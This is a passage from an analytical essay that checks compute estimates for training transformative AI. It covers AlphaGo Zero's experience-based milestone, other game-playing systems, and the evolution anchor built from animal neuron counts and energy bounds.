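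Carey's number of games therefore comes from one run and the compute figure from the other. AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee after about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of the published total. Its games would take 285 years at a human pace, and spreading the compute over that time gives about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per second, roughly a six-hundredth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain. By this count, AlphaGo Zero had 16 childhoods of experience but used about a fortieth of the computing a brain does in one childhood.

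The milestone is so much higher than AlphaGo Zero's own compute because it multiplies AlphaGo Zero's 285 years of experience by the computing speed of a brain. AlphaGo Zero is a fairly small network with its own training method, and nobody has trained a system that combines that much experience with that speed. A network as fast as a brain would have far more parameters, and by Cotra's reasoning it would need more experience to set them. However, a larger network might also learn more from each game. Multiplying the two numbers is reasonable only if these effects roughly cancel, and there is no evidence that they do.

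### Is general intelligence harder to learn than Go?

Carey thought the milestone might make general intelligence look too easy. A system that can do many different tasks has to take account of more things, and its actions lead to results in more complicated ways than moves in a board game do. It should therefore need more training examples than a Go program.

The Median Group's model includes a difficulty ratio, a number users can set for how much harder real life is to learn than Go. The group built the model in 2018 after hearing a scenario in which developers would soon create general intelligence with deep reinforcement learning, the method of trial, error and reward behind AlphaGo Zero. The group found the approach surprising and wanted a rough check of whether it was feasible.

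A ratio of 1 leaves Carey's milestone at 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s. If real life takes a thousand times as much experience, the total rises to 9 × 10^27 FLOP. A ratio of one sixteenth brings it down to the compute of an ordinary childhood. The result depends heavily on this ratio, and Go provides no way to measure it. Carey suggested comparing how much experience AI systems had needed for various problems and extrapolating to harder ones, but this would still require a scale on which to place general intelligence.

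Real life also differs from Go in how easily a system can practice and tell what worked. AlphaGo Zero could play thousands of games at once because it had a perfect simulator, and every game ended with a clear winner. A system learning to run a business can't replay the same year a million times, and may never find out which of its decisions mattered. These differences could mean that learning general abilities by self-play takes much more computing. They may also be a reason to learn those abilities another way, such as from the written record of what people have tried.

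Carey also gave reasons why the milestone might be too high. Simulating a brain may take much more computing than the brain needs for thinking, so a total based on simulation could be too large by a factor of ten or more. Using Carlsmith's estimate instead of Carey's middle value lowers the total by a factor of 1,000 for this reason. Another reason is that AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, whereas a general system could start from existing knowledge. As evidence that this helps, Carey wrote that the original AlphaGo, which had studied human games, needed about a tenth as many games as AlphaGo Zero.

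That comparison doesn't hold up. Carey gives the original AlphaGo's total as hundreds of thousands of games. The passage quoted in support mentions 160,000 human games, but it also describes training on 10,000 batches of 128 games, which makes 1.28 million. The original AlphaGo also had a separate network for judging who was winning, and the 2016 paper about the program reports that this network learned from 30 million positions, each from a different game. Most of these games were played quickly, without any search, but the total was still more than AlphaGo Zero needed. The original AlphaGo was also weaker than AlphaGo Lee.

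Silver and colleagues ran a fairer test of how much human knowledge helps. They trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of human experts. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours, after perhaps 1.6 million games. Records of human games were therefore a good substitute for the early part of self-play. If the same were true of general abilities, existing knowledge would reduce the total computing needed, but a system would still need a great deal more practice, at least if it were meant to go well beyond its teachers.

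### How much experience do other game systems need?

AlphaGo Zero is one case, and the amount of experience varies enormously from one system to another.

| System | Amount of play |
|---|---|
| DQN, Atari games (2015) | About 38 days for each game |
| EfficientZero, Atari games (2021) | About 2 hours for each game |
| AlphaGo Zero, on passing AlphaGo Lee (2017) | 285 years |
| KataGo, main run for its first paper (2019) | 480 years |
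| AlphaStar, each agent (DeepMind, 2019) | Up to 200 years |
| AlphaStar, total (Cotra) | 317,000 years |
| OpenAI Five (Cotra) | 6,300 years |
| OpenAI Five (OpenAI, 2019) | 45,000 years |

The table converts Cotra's figures of 10,000 lifetimes for AlphaStar and 200 for OpenAI Five into years. Neither figure closely matches what the developers announced. OpenAI reported in April 2019 that OpenAI Five had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota, which is about 1,400 lifetimes as Cotra counts them, or seven times Cotra's figure.

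For AlphaStar, Cotra's figure is higher than DeepMind's announcements suggest. DeepMind announced in January 2019 that each of its agents had experienced up to 200 years of StarCraft in 14 days. For a later version, it trained twelve agents for 44 days. If all of them had played at the earlier pace, the total would have been about 7,500 years, a fortieth of Cotra's figure. The later agents may have played faster, so this is only a rough check. Cotra's figures imply that AlphaStar had 50 times as much experience as OpenAI Five, but the announcements suggest that OpenAI Five may have had more.

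The total also depends on whether one counts the experience of a single agent or of the whole group, since AlphaStar's agents learned by playing against one another. AlphaStar did not start from scratch, because its developers first trained it to imitate human players. Even with that start, it did not learn as quickly as a person, and it played far more than any person could in a lifetime.

Later Go programs needed much less computing to train. David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street created KataGo, an open-source program that also learns from random play. An early version reached roughly professional strength after a week on about 30 GPUs. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the robotics researcher Eric Jang said that KataGo had cut the compute needed to train a very strong Go program by a factor of 40, though he wasn't certain that it was stronger than AlphaGo Zero. He also said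 that someone could now rebuild such a program with a few thousand dollars of rented computing.

KataGo needed less compute than AlphaGo Zero but not much less experience. Its main run used about 4.2 million games, nearly as many as AlphaGo Zero's short run. Wu saved compute partly by using a shorter search for most moves. He also trained the network to predict which player would end up with each point on the board, so it learned more from each game than it would have from the result alone. Carey's method would give an even higher milestone for KataGo's games than for AlphaGo Zero's, although KataGo took far less compute to train.

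Systems for Atari video games, by contrast, have improved by using much less experience. DQN, a DeepMind network that learned to play from the picture on the screen, had about 38 days of practice on each game. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye and colleagues, 2021) describes EfficientZero, which practised for about two hours, or one five-hundredth as long. Across 26 games, its median score was 109 per cent of a human tester's. The testers had also practised for about two hours, so on these games the system needed no more experience than a person did.

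EfficientZero learned so quickly because it did more calculation with each moment of play. It built its own model of how a game behaved and used the model to look ahead, much as AlphaGo Zero used the rules of Go. DQN did very little computing for its weeks of practice. OpenAI estimated that training an early version took 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP, which a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do in a little over two seconds. Later systems could therefore use much more computing to learn from less play.

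The Atari result is impressive because the human testers already knew a great deal about moving objects, obstacles and enemies, while EfficientZero began each game knowing nothing. But the games are simple, many of them reward quick reactions, and EfficientZero did badly in several, which the median score doesn't show. Two hours of Atari is no better a guide to general intelligence than 285 years of Go. Together, the two results show that Carey's factor of 16 could easily have been close to 1, or more than 1,000, if a different system had been famous in 2018.

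### Picking up an unfamiliar game

People can also learn a game they have never seen within minutes. In 2020, Cotra noted that no AI model could learn a complex new skill such as a game that quickly, although researchers had tried various ways to build one that could. Cotra estimated that training an ordinary network to learn new video games as well as a person does would cost about $200 million, if the network had to be at least a tenth the size of a mouse's brain.

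ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this ability by scoring how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar games. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The difference suggests that the score depends a good deal on the software around the model, as well as on the model.

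AlphaGo Zero's parameters were random when it began, so its games of Go were practically all the experience it had. A large language model such as GPT-6.2 Astra has already read an enormous amount of text before its first ARC-AGI-3 game, including rules, puzzles, strategy guides and ordinary facts such as that keys open doors. Developers also give models practice on many other tasks. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that Astra needs less experience than AlphaGo Zero did. An adult who picks up a new card game in ten minutes is likewise drawing on decades of experience that a newborn baby doesn't have.

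ARC-AGI-3 measures the extra experience an already trained model needs to learn one more game. Carey's formula uses the total, including everything the model learned earlier. The two numbers were almost the same for AlphaGo Zero, but they may differ by many orders of magnitude for a pretrained model. A total for GPT-6.2 Astra would have to include all its text and practice, converted into years by some rule. GPT-3's training text alone came to 100 lifetimes or 3,000 times a child's language, depending on the rule.

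The result weakens the assumption that a machine has to spend centuries on each new skill. A developer can do the general training once, and each copy of the model can then learn new games with little extra computing. The amount of computing needed for the general training then matters much more than the difficulty of any particular game. AlphaGo Zero provides little evidence about that amount, because it never used what it learned about Go for anything else.

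Large systems that learn a single game from scratch have become rare. In Epoch AI's data, the number of language models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP rose rapidly after 2021, while no new game-playing models appeared at that scale.

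## How much computing did the evolution of nervous systems involve?

People designed AlphaGo Zero's network and learning method, whereas evolution produced the human brain by testing an enormous number of nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years. The brain-evolution milestone is the computing needed to simulate all those nervous systems. The main estimates run from 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Recent counts of animals suggest that one of the best-known estimates assumes about twenty times too many neurons, but this matters much less than the disagreement over how much computing each neuron does.

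### Counting the neurons

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) worked out the figures that Carey later used. Their paper, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, examines the argument that engineers could create intelligence by running an artificial version of evolution on a fast enough computer. To estimate how fast, they had to decide which parts of evolution to count. Much of evolution may have gone into developing the chemistry that gives cells their energy, which an engineer with a power supply doesn't need to reinvent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore started with the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago. This leaves out most living things, since about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and other simple cells are alive today, compared with perhaps 10^19 insects.

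They also counted neurons rather than animals. An evolutionary algorithm makes many varied copies of a program, tests them and keeps the best, and the tests usually take most of the computing. Testing a brain would probably require simulating it while it developed, learned and acted, so an animal with more neurons would take more computing to test.

Shulman and Bostrom gave each of 10^19 insects the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which makes 10^24 neurons. They added a factor of ten for all other animals, so their world has 10^25 neurons at any one time. They meant this to be on the high side, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. The total is then:

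total FLOP = 10^25 neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 3.15 × 10^16 seconds

The last number is the number of seconds in a billion years. They estimated the computing needed to simulate a neuron using the range of models described earlier, from about 1 FLOP/s, for a model that treats many neurons as a group, to 10^10 FLOP/s, for a neuron divided into many compartments. The totals are 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Carey gives them as 3 × 10^21 and 3 × 10^31 petaflop/s-days, although the products in his footnotes would round to 4 rather than 3.

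Shulman and Bostrom stated their result as the speed a computer would need to simulate the billion years of evolution in one year. It would have to run a billion times faster than evolution did, which takes 10^34 FLOP/s if each neuron needs 1 FLOP/s, and 10^44 if each needs 10^10. Their paper gives the range as 10^31 to 10^44. The upper figure is right, but the lower one is a thousand times too small, because it implies only 0.001 FLOP/s per neuron. They put the least demanding models two or three orders of magnitude below the 1,000 FLOP/s of a simple neuron, so they may have subtracted the three orders twice.

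The mistake affects one of their conclusions. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and they noted that ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, a supercomputer would reach about 10^31 FLOP/s after a century. They wrote that a century would not be enough, which is hard to reconcile with their printed lower figure but is true of the corrected one, which is about a thousand times higher than 10^31 FLOP/s.

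### Why Cotra counted worms

Cotra based the evolution anchor on nematodes, a group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. Cotra put their population at 10^20 to 10^22 and took the middle of that range. Each worm gets 10^4 FLOP/s, or a little over one FLOP per second for each of the roughly 7,500 synapses in *C. elegans*:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra based her estimate of the computation needed to evolve the human brain on nematodes because human brains contribute very little to the total. There were no people for nearly all of evolutionary history, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each do 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, which is close to the 10^25 for nematodes, but Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before farming at under ten million. At Cotra's rate, ten million people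 would do 10^22 FLOP per second, a thousandth of the nematode figure.

One can also add up the computing done by the brains of everyone who has ever lived. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there*, which Paul Christiano commissioned, uses a figure of 1.07 × 10^11 people and assumes they lived for 30 years on average. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, their brains have done about 10^35 FLOP altogether, a millionth of Cotra's total.

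Cotra's calculation uses 10^16 seconds, or about 320 million years, which is too short. The report dates the first nervous systems to about 600 million years ago (1.9 × 10^16 seconds) and later refers to about a billion years (3.2 × 10^16 seconds). Using these longer periods would raise the total to 2 or 3 × 10^41, a small change for an estimate this rough.

Cotra spent less time on this anchor than on any other and mentioned ways it could be too low. It leaves out whatever came before true neurons. For early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might also take more computing than simulating the nervous system. The calculation is also vague about which animals' computing it covers. Cotra writes of the "average ancestor", but most nematodes that ever lived were not ancestors of humans. The figure of 10^21 animals makes sense only as a count of everything with a nervous system,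 including animals that were not our ancestors.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, cites an Epoch AI estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The worms in Cotra's estimate would do that much computing in about two seconds.

### Why the two estimates agree

Cotra's 10^41 is close to the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but this may not confirm either estimate. The table breaks both estimates down by neuron. For Cotra's, it divides 10^4 FLOP/s per worm by the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, which gives about 33 FLOP/s per neuron.

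| Estimate | Neurons alive at once | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for all neurons | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3 × 10^23 | 33 | 10^25 | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, groups of neurons | 10^25 | 1 | 10^25 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | 10^25 | 1,000 | 10^28 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 10^25 | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10^31 | 4 × 10^47 |
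| Shulman and Bostrom, many compartments | 10^25 | 10^10 | 10^35 | 3 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom assume 33 times as many neurons as Cotra, but at the low end of their range they assume only 1 FLOP/s per neuron, compared with Cotra's 33. These differences cancel, so the threefold gap between the two totals comes from the length of time assumed. Shulman and Bostrom's total would have been 10^43 FLOP if they had used Cotra's figure for each neuron, and Cotra's would have been nearly 4 × 10^45 FLOP with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons.

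The agreement is therefore partly an accident, but not entirely, because both estimates at the low end are for roughly the least computing that could reproduce what a nervous system does. The top of Shulman and Bostrom's range is for simulating neurons in great physical detail, and the difference between reproducing what a nervous system does and simulating it in that detail accounts for all ten orders of magnitude in their range.

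### How many animals are there?

Biologists have counted small animals more carefully since these estimates appeared. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) combined about 7,000 measurements from around 500 sites. They estimate that the soil contains 10^19 arthropods (a group that includes insects, spiders, mites and crustaceans), give or take a factor of two, and that those living above ground add little to the total.

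This figure looks like the same 10^19 that Shulman and Bostrom took from a 1952 source, but more than 95 per cent of the animals in it are mites and springtails, which are not insects. Eukaryote Writes Blog looked into the literature behind the usual figure of 10^19 insects and found that those counts tended to include mites and springtails. The soil can have at most about 5 × 10^17 insects, a twentieth of what Shulman and Bostrom assumed. Ants account for about 5 × 10^16 of them.

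The figure of 10^5 neurons for a fruit fly was too low, which makes up for a little of this. Researchers counted 199,380 cells in its brain, about 90 per cent of them neurons, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Fruit Flies and Mosquitos Are ‘Brainier’ Than Most People Suspect*. That makes about 180,000 neurons, nearly twice that figure. Nobody has made a similar count for springtails. Eukaryote Writes Blog uses 5,800 neurons, which assumes that the number of neurons shrinks in proportion to the body.

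The best recent figure for nematodes supports Cotra's estimate of 10^21. Van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther, in *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios*, estimate that 4.4 × 10^20 live in surface soils. Eukaryote Writes Blog adds about 9 × 10^19 on the ocean floor, based on a survey of animals at different depths. Together these come to a little over half of Cotra's figure, without counting any nematodes deeper in the soil or inside other animals. Cotra's calculation still gives 10^41 with this lower population and the full 600 million years, because the two corrections cancel.

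The next table combines these counts with Eukaryote Writes Blog's figures for other animals.

| Animals | Number alive | Neurons in each | Total neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes in surface soil | 4.4 × 10^20 | 302 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Nematodes on the ocean floor | 9 × 10^19 | 302 | 3 × 10^22 |
| Mites and springtails | about 10^19 | 5,800 | 6 × 10^22 |
| Insects and other larger soil arthropods | up to 5 × 10^17 | 180,000 | up to 9 × 10^22 |
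| Fish | up to 3 × 10^16 | 5 million | up to 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Copepods and similar small sea animals | 8 × 10^18 | a few hundred | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| Humans (2015) | 7.3 × 10^9 | 86 billion | 6 × 10^20 |
| Birds | 3 × 10^11 | 226 million | 7 × 10^19 |

The total is about 4 × 10^23 neurons, roughly a twenty-fifth of Shulman and Bostrom's figure. Their overestimate came mainly from insects, but their factor of ten for other animals was also too high. They gave copepods, birds, reptiles and mammals as examples of the animals it covered, but these groups add little to the total. Nematodes and fish add substantially more, and including them brings the total to about three times the number of neurons in land arthropods.

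Some of these numbers are very uncertain. The figure for fish is based on an estimate that the oceans contain 10^10 tons of them. It assumes that nearly all are as small as a bristlemouth, a deep-sea fish about four centimetres long, and have as many neurons as a zebrafish. If larger fish make up more of the weight, the number of fish neurons falls to about 4 × 10^22. Eukaryote Writes Blog also gives two upper figures for nematodes, 7.7 × 10^23 in its summary and 2.7 × 10^24 in the full text. Even the higher one would leave the total well below 10^25.

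### Do the smallest animals really do most of the computing?

Tiny animals contribute so many neurons because their numbers more than make up for their small nervous systems. A person has almost 300 million times as many neurons as a nematode, but before farming there were about 10^14 nematodes for every person. Tiny animals also have more neurons in total than most kinds of large animals, though by a smaller margin. Fish are the exception because the oceans hold so many small fish, each with millions of neurons.

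Neuron counts are a good guide to computing only if neurons in different animals do about the same amount, and they may not. *C. elegans* has about 25 synapses per neuron, while a person has 1,000 to 10,000. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain comes to about 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, 300 times what Cotra assumed for a worm neuron. If fish neurons are closer to human ones, fish could together perform up to 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP/s, more than a hundred times Cotra's estimate for nematodes.

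Eukaryote Writes Blog estimates that vertebrates, nearly all of them fish, have accumulated 1.5 × 10^31 to 5 × 10^31 neuron-years, where a neuron-year is one neuron alive for one year. At 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, that comes to between 5 × 10^42 and 2 × 10^43 FLOP, or about 50 to 170 times Cotra's figure for all animals. This assumes that a fish neuron needs as much computing as a human one, which may well make the estimate too high. Cotra's figure, however, assumes that all the animals with larger brains can be ignored.

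### How long have there been this many neurons?

Both main estimates take the number of animals alive at one moment and assume it held throughout evolution. Animals were probably much rarer at the start. Insects appeared about 470 million years ago and spread mainly after they began to fly, about 324 million years ago. Predatory fish did not become diverse until about 360 million years ago.

Eukaryote Writes Blog tried to allow for this in two ways. One was to assume that today's number of neurons, on a low estimate, has existed only since the first insects:

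2.3 × 10^23 neurons × 470 million years = 1.1 × 10^32 neuron-years

The other method was to assume that the number of neurons rose and fell with the total mass of plants and animals over the past 540 million years. This gave 6.8 × 10^32 neuron-years, using a published graph of past biomass that relies partly on climate modelling. Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons over a billion years come to 10^34 neuron-years, 15 to 90 times the results of these two methods.

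With these lower figures and the same range of FLOP/s per neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's totals fall to between 3 × 10^39 and 2 × 10^50 FLOP. At Carlsmith's 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, the total would be 3 × 10^43 to 2 × 10^44 FLOP, though that rate is probably too high for the many neurons that have few synapses. Better counts of animals have lowered the estimate by one or two orders of magnitude, but it is still uncertain by ten orders of magnitude because of the range of FLOP/s per neuron.

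### Estimates from sunlight

Another approach estimates computation from the energy available to animals instead of counting them. The forecaster Ege Erdil treated the Earth as a computer that runs on about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, roughly the sunlight the planet absorbs. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil started from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of deep space, this energy would allow 10^47 erasures a year.

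Erdil then reduced the figure to make it more realistic. Each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, and real systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy. Most of the sunlight has nothing to do with evolution, which removes another factor of 100 to 1,000. The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which raises the minimum energy a hundredfold. Together, these reductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil used 11, which leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The full range for a billion years would be 10^43 to 10^46.

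According to *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025), the latest Nvidia chips use about 10^-11 joules per FLOP. A billion years of sunlight is 4 × 10^33 joules, so chips that used all of it could perform 4 × 10^44 FLOP. Erdil's total of 10^45 FLOP is more than twice that. It implies that life has got more computing out of the planet's sunlight than current chips would, even though most of that sunlight only warms the land, sea and air. His total therefore looks like a generous estimate of what nervous systems have done.

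Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), who wrote their draft during a mentoring programme, replaced the theoretical minimum with the energy people actually use. They calculated the energy used per FLOP first for the human brain alone, then for the whole body, based on the calories a person eats. They reasoned that the average joule of sunlight surely produces less computing than a joule used by a person, so either rate should give an upper bound. They got 6 × 10^40 FLOP from the brain's rate and 2 × 10^40 from the body's, both a little below Cotra's 10^41.

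The stated method gives a very different answer. A brain that runs on 20 watts and does 10^15 FLOP/s uses 2 × 10^-14 joules for each FLOP:

(4 × 10^24 joules a year × 10^9 years) ÷ (2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP) = 2 × 10^47 FLOP

That is about three million times the published bound. The body uses around 100 watts, which gives 4 × 10^46 FLOP and a gap of similar size. The overview of their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, describes the same division of energy by energy per FLOP. The text includes no other factor that would explain the difference, so readers cannot reproduce the results from it.

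Some large reduction would be reasonable, because very little of the energy in sunlight reaches a nervous system. Suppose plants store a thousandth of it, animals eat a tenth of what plants store, and nervous systems use a hundredth of what animals eat. These shares reduce the total by a factor of a million, to 2 × 10^41 FLOP. Each share is a rough guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the result is hardly independent support for Cotra's number. It does show that Ahuja and Schmidt could have reached a figure like theirs by sensible steps. A reduction for the inefficiency of living things, like the one Erdil made, would be a mistake here, because the brain's measured energy use already includes that inefficiency.

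But a result with such reductions would no longer be a firm upper bound, since it would depend on guesses about where the energy goes. The stated reasoning gives a bound of 2 × 10^47, which is higher than Erdil's estimate and doesn't narrow the range much.

With the energy approach, it is also hard to separate computing from everything else that living things do. Ahuja and Schmidt were unsure whether events such as the loss of a gene from a population should count as processing information. If all cell chemistry counts, neurons may be a small part of the total. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *thermodynamics computation*, life as a whole gets orders of magnitude more computation from the energy in sunlight than supercomputers get from the energy they use. Most life, including plants and bacteria, has no nervous system. Shulman and Bostrom would leave such computing out, on the grounds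 that an engineer can get energy and materials without evolving them.

The energy that nature used doesn't limit how much a simulation would need, because, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, a computer may need more energy to simulate a process than the process itself takes. On current chips, 10^41 FLOP would use 10^30 joules, as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in 250,000 years. The top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10^51 FLOP, would take millions of times as much energy as the Earth has absorbed in a billion years.

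## Is evolution's total an upper limit on what engineers would need?

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should need no more computing to do the same. If that is right, Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP for the evolution of nervous systems is an upper limit on what they would need. Natural selection was so inefficient that they would probably need far less. But the argument assumes that engineers could build a suitable world for simulated animals and choose a suitable range of brain designs to try. It also assumes that evolution would usually produce intelligence on a planet like Earth. Nobody can check this directly, because people could only find themselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence.

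### What the argument assumes

The philosopher David Chalmers and Moravec both argued from evolution that AI is feasible, and Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument. In the first, if a blind process found a design for intelligence, such designs can't be extremely hard to find, so engineers will probably find one too, by whatever method. This version needs no estimate of computing, but it does need an independent reason to think that engineers are good at such problems. In the second, engineers repeat evolution's search on a computer, which should get similar results if it applies as much selection as nature did. Only this second version makes evolution's total an upper limit on the computing needed.

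Cotra treated evolution's total as a soft limit. She gave about a 10 per cent chance that a transformative model would need more computing than her evolution hypothesis predicts, with 2020 algorithms. She thought 25 per cent was defensible but didn't see how anyone could defend 50. She reasoned partly that 10^41 FLOP would let developers train a model more than 10^8 times as large as those of 2020, on far more data than existing trends suggest it would need. She doubted that experts could be confident such a training run would fail, because few had ever considered one that large.

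### How much of evolution's effort could engineers avoid?

Natural selection favors animals that leave more descendants, and intelligence only sometimes helps enough to make up for the energy it uses and the slower growth it requires, especially in places where animals die young. Much selection also acts on other traits, such as immune defenses and parasites' ways of evading them. Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring, and evolution tests two mutations separately even when their effects are similar. Evolution can also get stuck with a design that every small change makes worse, even if a larger change would improve it.

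Engineers could avoid much of this. They could select directly for problem-solving, using tests that gradually get harder. Cotra adds that they could use much smaller populations, since the number of animals alive in nature depends on how many the environment can feed and isn't kept low to save computing. They could also measure ability more accurately than nature does, because a clever animal may still die in a flood, and they could test a simulated brain for less than a lifetime.

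Shulman and Bostrom think these improvements could save many orders of magnitude, but they found no good way to estimate how many. As far as they know, it could be 5, 10 or 25. Those savings would reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16. The last figure is hardly credible, since a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does that much in ten seconds. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude is more plausible at the top of Shulman and Bostrom's own range, where it would reduce 3 × 10^51 FLOP to 3 × 10^26.

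Machine learning provides some evidence that the savings are large. The animals in Cotra's estimate do 10^25 FLOP every second, so the 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar amount to a hundredth of a second of evolution. If its developers had been no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. Instead it played StarCraft very well. Cotra makes the same point about recognizing objects and controlling movement, which animals were under strong pressure to do well. But the comparison overstates the engineers' advantage, because AlphaStar does only one thing and began by imitating people, whose abilities evolution had already produced.

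Much of the advantage comes from gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. Each test in an evolutionary algorithm gives a single score, which doesn't show which of the random changes to a network helped. Gradient descent calculates, for every parameter at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. With a billion parameters, finding this out by changing them one at a time would take a billion extra runs of the network, while calculating the gradient takes about as much computing as two runs. The practical saving is smaller, because evolutionary algorithms can change many parameters together and don't need to know the effect of each. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the researcher Marius Hobbhahn cut the evolution anchor's weight in the forecast from 10 to 3 per cent because he thought evolutionary algorithms were so inefficient.

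Gradient descent does not replace everything that evolution did. It adjusts the parameters of a network that somebody has already designed, and it needs a measure of error that changes smoothly with those parameters. A participant in the online discussion *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines* accepts that gradient descent is probably a faster way to search, but argues that developers are still using it on the large space of possibilities that evolution explored, not the much smaller one that a child's brain explores after birth.

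Cotra expected developers to improve on evolution but did not lower the anchor. She wanted to keep the report simple, and she thought the higher figure might make up for anything the count of nervous systems had missed. Another of her anchors, for a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting about a year, had a median of 10^38 FLOP. Lowering the evolution anchor by several orders of magnitude would have put it below that one, which seemed odd for a hypothesis meant to represent unusually inefficient training.

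### How much would the simulated world cost?

Cotra's total covers nervous systems and nothing else. An animal also needs surroundings to sense and act in, which nature provided for free but a computer would have to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt describe two examples that the forecaster Nuño Sempere used to suggest the cost. A computer good enough to run the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and one used for a detailed model of the Earth's atmosphere could perform 4.1 × 10^13. Running each for Cotra's 10^16 seconds gives:

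Minecraft: 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 5 × 10^27 FLOP

Atmosphere: 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 4 × 10^29 FLOP

The atmospheric figure is about a hundred times too high for that model, because the computer took only 25 minutes to simulate a day. Even uncorrected, the figure would raise Cotra's total by only one part in 250 billion. The increase is so small because 10^21 animals share a single world, and simulating their nervous systems takes 10^25 FLOP/s. Simulating the world would need 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for each square metre of the Earth's surface to take as much computing as simulating the animals.

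Simulating the animals' surroundings would take much more computing if the amount grew with the number of animals. A computer running Minecraft handles one player's surroundings. If each of Cotra's 10^21 worms needed that much computing, simulating the world would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, or 50 million times as much as simulating the nervous systems. Each worm's nervous system takes only 10^4 FLOP/s, so anything more than very crude surroundings would take more computing than the worm. Engineers could reduce the computing needed by simulating fewer animals, or by starting with larger brains, for which the surroundings would be a smaller share of the total.

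Some critics would simulate far more than the surroundings. A blogger called Meandering Moose argued in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* that Cotra's limit may be much too low. Evolution changes DNA, so a true upper limit might have to include the molecules of every organism and its environment. Ahuja and Schmidt give the calculation as 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplied by a million for other life and the environment:

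10^10 × 10^28 × 10^6 atoms × 1 FLOP/s per atom × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the factor of a million is unexplained, and that many of the atoms in people had nothing to do with the evolution of intelligence. They also think 1 FLOP/s per atom is far too low, because atoms affect one another. The earlier estimate of 10^43 FLOP/s for simulating a brain molecule by molecule supports this, since it works out to about 10^18 FLOP/s per molecule. A faithful molecular simulation of life on Earth would therefore take far more than 10^60 FLOP.

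However, this is the computing needed to copy what happened on Earth, and engineers only need a process that produces intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom think the best environment for this probably wouldn't imitate nature as closely as possible. AI programs already learn in abstract worlds such as mathematics and simple games, and a world designed to reward reasoning might work better than one that also rewards fast reflexes. Shulman and Bostrom also considered giving simulated animals robot bodies, so that the physics wouldn't have to be simulated. That would save computing, but the robots would have to operate in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

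### Which brain designs should the search include?

Jennifer Lin's *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) raises a problem that more computing may not solve. Before engineers can search for a brain, they have to decide which kinds of brain the computer may try. A narrow range could leave out every design that works, while a very wide one could contain so many bad designs that the search never finds a good one. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Lin also thinks that engineers would need to connect each brain to its world through a simulated body. She expects the world and the bodies to take a significant share of the computing, but not to be a technical obstacle.

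Lin thinks nobody knows how to specify a suitable range of designs. Brains have complicated connections that run in both directions, and they change their own structure during life, whereas most AI networks keep the design they started with. The computing needed to try every possible design would be an upper limit, but nobody could calculate it without first defining the range.

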